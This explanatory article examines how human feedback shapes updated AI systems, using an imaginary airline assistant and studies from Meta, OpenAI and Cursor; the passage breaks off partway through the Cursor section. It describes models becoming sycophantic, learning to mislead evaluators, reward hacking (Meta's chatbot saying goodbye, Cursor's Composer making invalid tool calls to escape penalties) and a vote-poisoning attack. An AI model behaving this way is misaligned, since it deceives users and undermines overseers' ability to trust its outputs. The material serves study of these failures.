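# Human Feedback Loops in Updated AI Systems and the Unpredictability They Introduce

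## How does human feedback change a model already in use?

In a human feedback loop, people's reactions to an AI system's outputs help determine how its makers change it. Many chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service tools work this way. A company releases a model and records some of its users' reactions, and its engineers draw on that record when they prepare the next version. This lets the company correct faults that only appear in real use. It also means that people who are used to one version regularly encounter another, and some of the differences may be unintended side effects of the update.

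Most of the systems concerned are large language models, programs that generate text piece by piece. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the surrounding software picks one. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. A deployed model is one used by people outside the team that trained it. Its weights normally stay the same between updates, so pressing a thumbs-down button does not immediately change them. The feedback has an effect only if someone collects it and acts on it.

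### One update cycle

An imaginary airline has an assistant that answers questions about refunds. The airline releases a new version every month, and in March the assistant writes 200,000 replies. An update cycle is one full round of using the model, collecting feedback, changing the model, testing it and releasing it.

Some passengers press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Others give up and ask for a human, which the software also logs. Support agents rewrite some of the assistant's drafts before sending them. Each of these is a feedback signal, a recorded reaction that the airline uses to judge an output. Deliberate ratings tend to be scarce. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that users of Meta's AI chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages; at that rate the airline would collect 200 hearts in March. Reactions that people give in the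 course of their work are far more plentiful. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, learns which of a model's suggestions programmers accept and reject, and that model handles over 400 million requests a day.

The airline's engineers can use this record to train the model in two ways. The simpler is fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on a smaller set of examples. The engineers pair each passenger's question with the support agent's rewritten reply, then adjust the model's weights to make that reply more probable. The model then tends to give similar replies to similar questions, including questions that weren't in the examples.

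Ratings need a different treatment because a thumbs-down marks a reply as bad without supplying a better one. Engineers use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, each reply receives a number called the reward signal, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. No passenger is present to rate the thousands of practice replies, so engineers usually train a second model, the reward model, to estimate how a passenger would have rated them.

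Han and colleagues carried out this procedure at Meta with the hearts. They assembled a million examples, each containing up to ten turns of conversation, a reply, and a label for whether the user had left a heart. Because hearts are rare, the team raised their share of the examples to 10%, about a hundred times the natural rate. They trained a reward model on these examples to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart. The chatbot then wrote four replies to each prompt, and training adjusted its weights towards the one the reward model scored highest, with a penalty that limited how far the new version could differ from the old.

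Hearts were one of three rewards. The team trained two other reward models on expert annotators' judgements to score helpfulness and safety. In every run, the team gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and it tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts. At the highest weight for hearts, the predicted hearts rose most and the helpfulness score fell most. So the passengers' reactions affect the airline's model only after engineers have decided which to record, how to score them and how much they should count against everything else.

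Training produces a candidate, a version of the model that the airline has not yet released. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI examines candidates for ChatGPT. Staff run the model on fixed sets of questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and conversation. Experts inside the company also talk to it, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Separate safety evaluations can block a release. The last step is an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version while the others keep the old one, and OpenAI compares the two groups' ratings and patterns of use.

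The A/B test is the only one of these checks in which ordinary users take part. In Meta's test, each of the three versions answered at least a million prompts. The version with the highest weight on hearts received 28% more hearts than the version with no weight on them. If the starting rate was near 0.1%, that increase amounts to only about three extra hearts per 10,000 messages.

If the airline is satisfied, it releases the candidate in April and the cycle begins again. If problems appear afterwards, it can roll back to the earlier version. The one-month interval is arbitrary. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours for Cursor's coding model in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

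### Changes that leave the weights alone

Much of what people experience as a changed model involves no training. The assistant consists of a model and the components around it, and engineers can change any of them.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. If passengers complain about long answers, an engineer can add "Keep replies under 80 words" and put it into effect the same afternoon. A filter is a separate program that checks text entering or leaving the model, and might block any reply containing a passport number. The remaining software determines which policy documents the model receives along with the question, whether it can look up a booking, and which of several models handles the request. A passenger who notices that the assistant has become curt cannot tell which of these has changed.

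Engineers can read a system prompt and restore the old behaviour by deleting the new line. A change to the weights is harder to inspect because it spreads over billions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a rule about refunds. Changing the weights also takes longer. Han and colleagues needed one to two days on 256 specialised processors for a single training run. Even going back to old weights can take time. When OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, it revised the system prompt in a night, but the full rollback took around 24 hours.

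Even a fast, readable instruction can be unsafe. The 80-word limit, for example, applies to every reply, but some refund rules can't be explained in 80 words.

Companies also tend to release several changes at once. OpenAI tests many small adjustments to its training separately and then combines them into a single model. A monthly release from the airline might contain new weights, a revised prompt and an updated policy document. If refusals rise in April, any of the three could be the cause, or two changes that are harmless on their own could be interacting badly.

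### Who takes part, and what each can see

Four groups contribute to the cycle. Users, here the airline's passengers, receive the system's outputs in ordinary use. Operators, such as the airline's support agents, run or supervise the system as part of their job. Paid annotators judge replies for training, usually according to written guidelines. Maintenance engineers monitor the deployed model and change its data, training, instructions or surrounding software. The table shows a typical division of these roles for the airline.

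| Role | What they see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| User (passenger) | Their own conversation and, eventually, whether the money arrives | Nothing directly; they can leave a rating or complain |
| Operator (support agent) | Many conversations, the booking records and the disputes that follow | The reply or refund in front of them |
| Paid annotator | Replies out of context, alone or in pairs, with guidelines for judging them | The labels that go into training |
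| Maintenance engineer | Logs, average ratings, test results and a sample of conversations | Weights, system prompt, filters, software, and the decision to release or roll back |

The people who notice a model's faults are often not the people who can fix them. The support agent is probably the first to notice that the new version mishandles refunds for split bookings, but cannot alter the model. The engineer can alter it, but sees mostly averages, since no one reads all 200,000 replies a month. Annotators influence training more directly than any passenger does, but they have no refund at stake. Han and colleagues designed their system to address this difference between annotators and users, arguing that experts who follow guidelines may not share the priorities of everyday users. However, users seldom react warmly to a refusal, even a correct one, so the heart-based reward model gave lower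 scores to some valid refusals. The team therefore kept the annotators' safety scores in the mixture.

### Two meanings of "human in the loop"

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for two different arrangements. In one, a person approves individual decisions. The airline might require a support agent to confirm any refund above €300, so that the agent can block a wrong one. Blocking it doesn't change the model's weights, so the model may propose the same wrong refund an hour later. In the other arrangement, a person's reactions help to train the next version. That person doesn't block any current decisions but may influence thousands of replies next month. If the airline logs each rejected refund as a training example, an agent can do both with a single click, perhaps without knowing it.

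Authority over a single decision is a form of control. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) describes a distinction between control, which includes the capacity to act directly on a system, and oversight, which means watching the system, whether or not anyone later intervenes. By that standard, the agent who approves a payment controls it. A passenger who leaves a rating has no control, and does not really oversee the system either, because the passenger sees only one conversation.

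Human approval protects people only to the extent that the approver can tell which proposals to doubt. For this reason, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) warns that a human in the loop may create a "false sense of security". An experiment in *Human control redressed* partly supports this concern. Participants predicted an AI system's performance less well than other people's, and they overestimated how well they could predict it. This is probably partly because AI systems make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) observe in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* that systems which match human performance on average still make errors that look nonsensical to a person. The experiment did not concern updates, but if an agent spends March learning where the assistant goes wrong, an update in April could make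 some of that knowledge out of date without the agent being told.

### What "unpredictable" means for an update

In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) define predictability broadly, as the degree to which one can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" Their "predictability problem" covers correct outcomes as well as errors, because it concerns whether anyone could foresee the outcome at deployment. They argue that the design and development process is too long for anyone to account for every source of error, and that even a system without detectable errors may produce results that are formally correct but unwanted. They therefore want governance to address people and machine as a team. They also hold that those who design, develop and use the system have a duty of care that grows with the impact of the decisions it supports.

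The airline deploys a new version every month and can compare each one with the last, which allows a narrower definition of unpredictability. An update is unpredictable to the extent that its makers do not know, before release, which behaviours will change, by how much, or for whom.

Let *p* be the probability that the current version behaves in a certain way when it receives a certain kind of request, and let *q* be the same probability for the candidate. The update's effect on that behaviour is then *q* − *p*. Suppose the April version gives shorter replies, as the engineers wanted, and average ratings go up, but the share of replies mentioning the right to cash instead of a voucher falls from 96% to 71% among passengers whose flights the airline cancelled. The effect on that behaviour is −25 percentage points. Nobody set out to change it, and these passengers make up a small part of the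 average.

The randomness in a single version's answers is separate from the change an update causes. The software usually picks each piece of text partly by chance, so the March assistant can answer the same question twice in different words, and 4 times in 100 it leaves out the cash refund. Engineers can measure this variation by putting the question to each version 1,000 times, which will give them *p* and *q* to within a few percentage points. They can also remove most of it by setting the software to pick the most probable piece every time, but the update could still change the answer. Engineers must also think to ask about cancelled flights, and repeating questions doesn't help them do that.

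A system can also surprise people without being updated. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) explains that "frozen" systems, which do not learn in use, are also unpredictable, for instance when the training data do not represent the problem well. The March assistant may fail the first passenger who asks about a ticket paid for partly with air miles. That failure was there all along and *p* was unknown, whereas an update can disrupt behaviour that people had already checked and relied on.

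*Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) distinguishes unpredictability from unreliability, since a system can fail in a predictable way. If the assistant always gets group bookings wrong, the airline can send those to a human agent. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* shows why such knowledge is useful with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with an average performance of 62.5%. One system's performance depends mainly on how winding the road is and another's on fog, so a passenger could judge beforehand whether to set out. For two of the others, the pattern is complicated, if there is one. Systems with the same average can therefore fail in very different ways, and an update can cause negative flips, which are individual cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, without changing the average.

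Developers can predict some effects of human feedback better than others. Han and colleagues found that, across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the reward model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in later live tests. Those ten versions had not been trained directly to earn hearts, so the forecast may be less accurate for versions trained hard to raise that score. The forecast also covered only the number of hearts. To learn how the heart-trained versions' replies had changed, the team compared them by hand and mainly noticed a more positive and "bubbly" tone.

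Tone is a typical example of what testing can miss. Cursor says that existing benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, do not capture communication style well, although it matters to the people who use its coding model. OpenAI runs every check described above and still acknowledges, "We can't predict every issue." It relies partly on real-world use of a new version to reveal problems with subtle changes in tone or style.

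## What do users' and operators' reactions reveal, and what do they miss?

A developer that relies on real use to expose faults needs someone to react to a bad reply and software to record the reaction. Many bad replies get no reaction, and some get a favourable one. The kinds of feedback the developer collects also partly determine what it can learn.

### The main kinds of feedback signal

Ratings are the most direct signal. On Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, users rated about 0.6% of replies, in 2% of conversations, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025). That is six times the rate at which Meta's users left hearts, but at 0.6% the airline would still have no rating for 198,800 of its 200,000 replies in March. A thumbs-down also doesn't show why the user disliked the reply. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of the feedback features in chatbots, argues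 that companies should discuss the purpose and uses of these models with the public instead of only fitting outputs to users' preferences. A passenger can mark a reply as bad but can't use the button to object to software handling disputed refunds.

A written correction shows what was wrong and sometimes how to fix it. Passengers write one only if they still want an answer enough to keep trying, while support agents produce one every time they edit a draft.

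Follow-up messages are much more common than ratings. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled users' messages in 109 conversations from two public collections. LMSYS came from a site where visitors compare anonymous models, and WildChat came from a free chatbot that people used for everyday tasks. The team counted praise as positive feedback. They counted feedback as negative when users rephrased the request, said the reply was wrong (with or without correcting it), or asked for missing information. By this definition, 43 of 74 second messages in LMSYS and 30 of 34 in WildChat contained feedback, most of it negative.

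Software has to find this feedback before anyone can use it, and GPT-4o-mini caught only about 36% of the messages that Liu and colleagues had labelled as feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* reports that about 67% of Cider Chat's conversations could be analysed because they included follow-ups, but extremely negative messages made up only about 0.2% of the total and extremely positive ones 0.03%. The method also misses everyone who left after a single message, whether they were satisfied or had given up.

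Users can reveal their reactions without writing a message. Cursor records which suggestions users accept, and companies could also record whether a user copies or shares a reply. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) tracked the mouse movements of 59 paid workers, and their gaze through webcams, as they read replies to 1,336 questions. These data raised a reward model's accuracy at predicting the workers' preferences from 55% to 64%, so it was still wrong about a third of the time.

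Operators also give feedback by intervening. A support agent can override a proposed refund, and a safety driver can take over steering or braking when testing a self-driving car. How often they intervene depends on the person as well as the system. A cautious driver may take over in situations that the car would have handled, and once the driver brakes, nobody can observe what the car would have done.

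| Signal | How often it arrives | Who gives it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | On well under 1% of replies at Meta and Cider Chat | Users who choose to respond | Pleasure or displeasure with one reply |
| Written correction | Occasionally from users; with every draft an operator edits | Users who still want an answer, and operators | A specific fault, as the writer sees it |
| Follow-up message | Often, if the conversation continues | Users who stay | What the user still wants |
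| Kept or deleted edit | With nearly every suggestion | Users in the middle of a task | Whether the output seemed worth keeping at the time |
| Operator override | When an operator disagrees and has time to act | Support agents, clinicians | Disagreement with one decision |
| Takeover | When a driver senses danger | Safety drivers | The driver's estimate of immediate risk |

### Few people respond, and they are not typical

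Suppose that 90% of the assistant's replies in March are good, and that 0.2% of passengers who get a good reply press thumbs-up, while 2% of those who get a bad one press thumbs-down. The airline then collects 360 thumbs-up and 400 thumbs-down, which looks like 47% approval.

The airline can't infer the share of good replies from these counts. If only half the replies were good, and 0.36% of satisfied and 0.4% of dissatisfied passengers responded, it would collect the same 360 and 400. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) describes this ambiguity formally and proposes a statistical correction. The method requires knowing roughly how often thumbs-up arrive and how much more often people press thumbs-down. It also assumes a loose range for how much response rates vary between topics. In simulations on a public dataset, it estimated the true quality to within 4 to 13 percentage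 points. An error near 13 points could hide many of the changes an update causes.

The airline could still compare April with March if the bias stayed constant, but an update can change who responds. If the April version is friendlier and satisfied passengers become twice as likely to press the button, thumbs-up rise to 720 and apparent approval to 64%, even though the answers are no better.

Silence is just as hard to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that people often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy anything from casual conversation, even when they enjoy it. A model trained to produce replies that people copy could therefore learn which kinds of reply get copied but little about which ones satisfied people.

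### Politeness looks like approval

A passenger who writes "Thanks, I'll phone instead" is being polite about a failure, but software that treats thanks as praise will record a success. Liu and colleagues found a message that began "Good answer" and then asked the model to continue from step 17, which both praised the answer and complained that it was incomplete. Their scheme allowed only one label per message, so it could not record both.

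Even sincere praise may reward the wrong behavior. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. The researchers read examples and found users praising the model for answering improper requests that it could have refused. In many of the praised LMSYS exchanges, users were trying to "jailbreak" the model, or get it to break its safety rules, and were encouraging it to continue. Praise was more informative in WildChat, where it tended to follow clear and demanding requests, so the same words can be a useful training signal on one service and a harmful one on another.

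Careful human readers don't entirely solve this problem. Researchers often measure agreement between readers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Liu and colleagues reached 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback. Judging whether a whole conversation went well seems much harder. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critique of OpenAI's research on ChatGPT use, notes that annotators judging interaction quality in a sample of 149 conversations reached only 0.13.

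### The person often cannot see whether the task was done

The assistant tells a passenger that it has submitted her refund, and she gives that reassurance a thumbs-up. If the refund never reaches the payment system, she may not find out for weeks, and the thumbs-up will probably stay in the training data.

Approval and accuracy can move in opposite directions. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after training on human feedback. After training, more than 80% of the model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase, but in a marketplace test it also made more unverified claims and more often used true statements to mislead.

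The best-known experiment on this problem is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training Meta did with its hearts. The team used rewards that imitated human judgement to train small models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The team then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers in three minutes each and 10 students to judge the programs in ten, without telling them whether an output came from the original or the trained model. Training raised the evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly made the outputs more correct, and the evaluators made more mistakes when judging them.

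| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments more consistent. Its incorrect programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

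Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on the cause in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a blog post published by the machine-learning conference ICLR. They examined the original code and found that, during training, the software had cut the reading texts so short that about 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the text. The model being trained could therefore still learn to sound right, but it had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

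Chandna and colleagues corrected these faults in one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the general reward model. Accuracy then rose during training from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. They had also switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. When they kept those changes but shortened the texts again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though gains in reward no longer came with losses in accuracy. The missing text explains most of the lost accuracy, and the older model or the lack of reasoning may explain some of the reward hacking. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. They also accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead. Wen's team replied that they had limited the information intentionally, because real judges can't read everything either.

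The increases in the table are therefore weak evidence about what ordinary training does. The figures from before the training are more reliable, because they depend mainly on the evaluators. The evaluators misjudged about four in ten answers to reading questions, where guessing would have misjudged half, even though they had the text in front of them and earned twice as much for a correct verdict. Most passengers give a reply far less attention than these evaluators did.

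### An operator who trusts the system too much

Suppose the airline's assistant proposes 1,000 refunds, of which 100 are wrong. Attentive agents catch 80 of the errors, so the log shows 920 approvals. A few months later, after seeing the assistant get hundreds of cases right, the agents have stopped opening the booking records. In another 1,000 proposals with 100 errors, they catch only 20, so the log shows 980 approvals. The assistant's approval rate has risen from 92% to 98%, although its error rate hasn't changed.

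The log also contains 80 wrong refunds marked as correct, up from 20. If the airline fine-tunes on approved refunds, it will train the next version to repeat those errors. It will also have fewer rejections to learn from. Similarly, when a safety driver relaxes too much, the log shows fewer takeovers and the driving looks safer, until something happens that the driver fails to catch.

Even before the disputed training, Wen's evaluators accepted between 30% and 47% of the wrong outputs in the table, though they were not operating a system they knew. To find out how many approvals are mistaken, the airline would need someone to check a random sample against the booking records without knowing what the agent decided.

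### Does feedback contain anything a model could not work out itself?

If a strong model could find all the same faults by rereading its replies, the airline would have little reason to collect complaints. Liu and colleagues tested the value of complaints by asking GPT-4o-mini to write two replacements for each reply that users had criticised, one after reading the complaint and one from the original request alone. They then fine-tuned two small models on 20,000 replies of each kind.

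On 80 short test questions, the models trained on the complaint-informed replies scored higher in three of four comparisons. On longer and harder questions taken from real use, they scored lower in all four, in one case falling from 51.7 to 31.8. The researchers also tried training a model directly towards replies that users had praised and away from ones they had criticised, and the results were again mixed. They concluded that much can be learned about users from their feedback, but that it is a noisy signal for training.

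Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, suspected that the weakness lay in how researchers evaluate the results. They took good replies to 500 difficult requests and had a model make four faulty versions of each, planting a different kind of error each time, such as reversing cause and effect or deleting an essential detail. The same model wrote feedback explaining the correction for each of the 2,000 faulty replies. They asked a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, to repair the replies with and without the feedback. A second test used 1,000 real complaints from chat logs. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each repair dealt with the problem.

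Feedback raised the large model's success rate on the planted errors from 86.3% to 95.6%, and the small model's from 42.7% to 77.9%. On real complaints, the rate rose from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. In a smaller test, telling the models only that something was wrong, which is about as much as a thumbs-down conveys, raised success by 3 points for the large model and 10 for the small one. So the large model could find most faults without feedback, but a minority of cases depended on the user.

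The judge was poor at recognising those cases. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the pairs in which only the repair made with feedback had solved the problem and asked the judge, without showing it the complaint, which reply was better. For real complaints, it chose the successful repair 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. It tended to favour changes of style over corrections of substance. They also found that a model was a less accurate judge on problems it had been unable to fix alone.

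The results on planted errors are more convincing than those on real complaints. For real complaints, a new reply counted as a success if it addressed the complaint, which favors a model that has read the complaint. Human reviewers also agreed closely with the judge on planted errors (kappa 0.81) but only weakly on real complaints (0.24).

In both studies, automated judges often preferred replies written without the feedback. Liu's reward model chose the complaint-informed reply over the other replacement only 19% of the time when it saw just the original request, but 48% when it also saw the complaint. That difference fits Don-Yehiya's explanation that a judge can't credit a reply for meeting a wish it hasn't seen. Both studies also suggest that raw feedback needs sorting. Don-Yehiya's team discarded all praise, and its filter then rejected about 52% of the complaints because they reflected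 one person's wishes, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan.

Liu's team trained models and got mixed results, while Don-Yehiya's team only repaired individual replies and expects the benefit to carry over to training. The newer study therefore doesn't overturn the older one, but it does give a reason to doubt Liu's low scores, because GPT-4 graded the test questions and may have missed real improvements. The airline can reasonably treat a specific complaint as useful, provided that someone checks whether it applies to other passengers and whether the next version resolves it.

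### When someone distorts the feedback on purpose

Users can also give feedback in bad faith. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one user who could only send messages and vote on the replies could change what a model tells everyone after its next update. In the experiments, the votes made models more likely to accept invented facts and false financial news, and to write insecure code.

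The effect was strongest when the model had to choose between two statements. After training, it chose a false claim about an imaginary animal up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before. When it answered in its own words, it mostly kept to its original answers about invented facts and news, but it still wrote insecure code in 60% of its solutions. Scores on a general-knowledge test barely changed, so a developer relying on such a test would probably not notice the effect.

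A few hostile votes can sway a model even when honest votes far outnumber them, contrary to what many developers assume. In one experiment, honest votes outnumbered hostile ones by 100 to 1, and the model chose the false news 73% of the time, up from 34% with no hostile votes. The airline has even less protection, because it collects so few ratings that one persistent person could supply a large share of them.

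Hillel and colleagues used small, openly available models and trained them directly on the votes. Commercial developers may filter suspicious votes or limit how much one account can contribute, and the researchers could not examine those safeguards. It is not known whether the same method would work on a major chatbot.

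## How does training for approval produce behaviour nobody intended?

Passengers who sincerely reward the replies they like can push a model in a bad direction, just as hostile feedback can. The airline wants other things from its assistant besides approval, and any weight the engineers give to approval leaves less for the rest.

### Adding a reward weakens the others

Developers often score practice replies on several reward signals. In the simplest arrangement, they multiply each score by a weight, add up the results, and train the model to raise the total. A signal's influence depends largely on its share of the total weight, so adding a new signal weakens the old ones even if their weights stay the same. When Meta used its highest weight for hearts, the three weights summed to 1.3 instead of 1, so helpfulness's share fell from 70% to 54%.

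Suppose a passenger mistakenly tells the airline's assistant that her ticket entitles her to a cash refund. Reply A explains the rule correctly, but she won't enjoy reading it. Reply B agrees with her and gets the main point wrong. The airline scores each reply for expected approval, with weight *w*, and for accuracy, with weight 1 − *w*.

| Reply | Accuracy | Approval | Total at *w* = 0.40 | Total at *w* = 0.45 |
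|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct but unwelcome | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.700 | 0.675 |
| B: agreeable but wrong | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.680 | 0.703 |

Reply A's total is 0.90(1 − *w*) + 0.40*w*, or 0.90 − 0.50*w*. Reply B's is 0.50(1 − *w*) + 0.95*w*, or 0.50 + 0.45*w*. The two are equal when *w* is 0.40 ÷ 0.95, about 0.42. A scores higher below that point, and B scores higher above it. Moving *w* from 0.40 to 0.45 therefore reverses the ranking, while moving it from 0.10 to 0.15 does not. Other requests have different tipping points, and an engineer can't tell from the setting which of them a small change will cross.

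Because of the usual penalty for straying from the old version, training rarely replaces one reply with the other completely. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the standard formula for the ideal result of such training. The formula multiplies each reply's old probability by *e*^(β × reward), then rescales the results to add up to 1. The number β sets how hard training pushes towards high rewards. If the airline's old model gave A and B equally often, then at β = 10 the change in *w* from 0.40 to 0.45 raises B's share from 45% to 57%. At β = 100, the same change raises it from 12% to 94%.

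### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known update to go wrong in this way was OpenAI's change to GPT-4o, then the default model for most ChatGPT users. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with or flattered users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

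The update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of feedback, changes involving the model's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as another reward signal. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

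The airline's example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose *w* starts at 0.38 and two teams each propose a change that raises it by 0.03. Each team tests its own change at 0.41 and finds that the correct reply still wins. When both changes are released together, *w* is 0.44 and the agreeable reply wins.

OpenAI had several reasons to go ahead after its review. The fixed tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it, but the release process included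 no test for it.

The company launched the update despite the testers' unease because the signals from users were positive, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test was not fully independent of the training, because one of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had just turned into a reward. A model that had become better at pleasing raters would therefore do well on the test.

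The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday they started the full rollback. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. It attributes the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

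OpenAI's account of the failed review is convincing because it reflects badly on the company's own decisions. Its explanation of the cause is less certain. OpenAI calls it an "early assessment" and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It has not published an experiment that removes one change at a time to show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

### When does stronger training increase agreement?

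Shapira and colleagues examine the step that OpenAI's account leaves open, from people's preferences to a more agreeable model. Let *p* be the probability that the old version endorses a user's false belief. Under light training, the change in that probability is approximately

β × *p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting).

Training makes the model more sycophantic if agreeing earns a higher average reward than correcting, and less sycophantic if it earns a lower one. The middle term measures how undecided the old version was. It is about 0.01 when the model endorses the false belief 1% of the time and 0.21 at 30%, so the same reward gap has roughly twenty times the effect at 30%. The effect is smaller at 1% because the model produces few agreeable replies for training to reinforce.

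Average rewards may not predict the effect of heavy training, because the factor *e*^(β × reward) grows so quickly that a few agreeable replies with exceptionally high scores can outweigh many ordinary ones. If correcting the user earns more on average, light training would reduce sycophancy, but heavier training with the same reward could increase it. An engineer who tests a new reward at low strength could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about a full-scale run.

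To find out how often reward models favour agreement over correction, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer with "Are you sure?" For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The replies that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions.

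They then optimised for these rewards by having a model write several replies to each question and keeping the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy increased on the large minority of questions where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the rest. An overall average could hide that split. The experiments involved no live users, and the researchers had instructed the model to produce the agreeing and correcting replies they scored, so the 30–40% is not an estimate for ordinary conversations.

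The theory also suggests why user ratings may be riskier than annotators' ratings. The passenger who wrongly believes her ticket is refundable also rates the reply, while an annotator who reads her message later may not share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that reward models trained on the judgements of the people who wrote the prompts will be more sycophantic than those trained on independent judgements.

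### Why Meta's chatbot began saying goodbye

A model can gain approval in ways other than agreeing with users. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. Han and colleagues documented an example at Meta, where training a chatbot to receive more hearts from users made it say goodbye more often. Users often left a heart on the message that closed a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one.

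| Measure | Hearts weighted 0 | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts, live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score, automated | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn, especially when users typed gibberish or gave no clear instruction. One heart-trained version answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. Han and colleagues reported visible reward hacking only at the highest weight, but the share of replies with "bye" nearly tripled even at the lower weight of 0.1. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without hearts. The lower weight may therefore have produced the same tendency without readers noticing.

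Reward models often favour long replies, a well-known shortcut that the researchers had looked out for. They checked that scores for hearts depended only weakly on length, and the chatbot's replies barely changed in length. The precaution worked, but it couldn't prevent a shortcut they hadn't checked for.

The increase in hearts comes from real users and is the strongest result in the study, particularly at the higher weight, where the reported margin of error puts it between about 19% and 37%. At the lower weight, it is between just under 1% and about 19%. These ranges are probably too narrow, because the team assigned each user to one version but treated every prompt as independent. One enthusiastic user could have left several of the extra hearts.

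The value of the extra hearts is harder to judge. They increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, and the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. Han's team had chosen hearts partly because new users who left them were more likely to be active in their second week. That link existed before Meta trained a model to collect hearts, and a chatbot that hurries people towards the end of a conversation could weaken it. Han's team did not report whether more users came back during the live test.

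### Cursor's rewards and the work its model avoided

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of working programmers because the company finds people harder to simulate than computers. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported that Cursor releases a new version as often as every five hours, which lets each version learn mostly from its own conversations. They said that training on data from older versions would be more likely to push a behaviour beyond the point where it helps.

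Cursor reports two cases of reward hacking by its coding model, Composer. In one, the problem involved tool calls, the commands Composer writes to do things like open a file. A call is invalid if it is in the wrong format, and Cursor originally discarded any example that contained one. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example brought no penalty.

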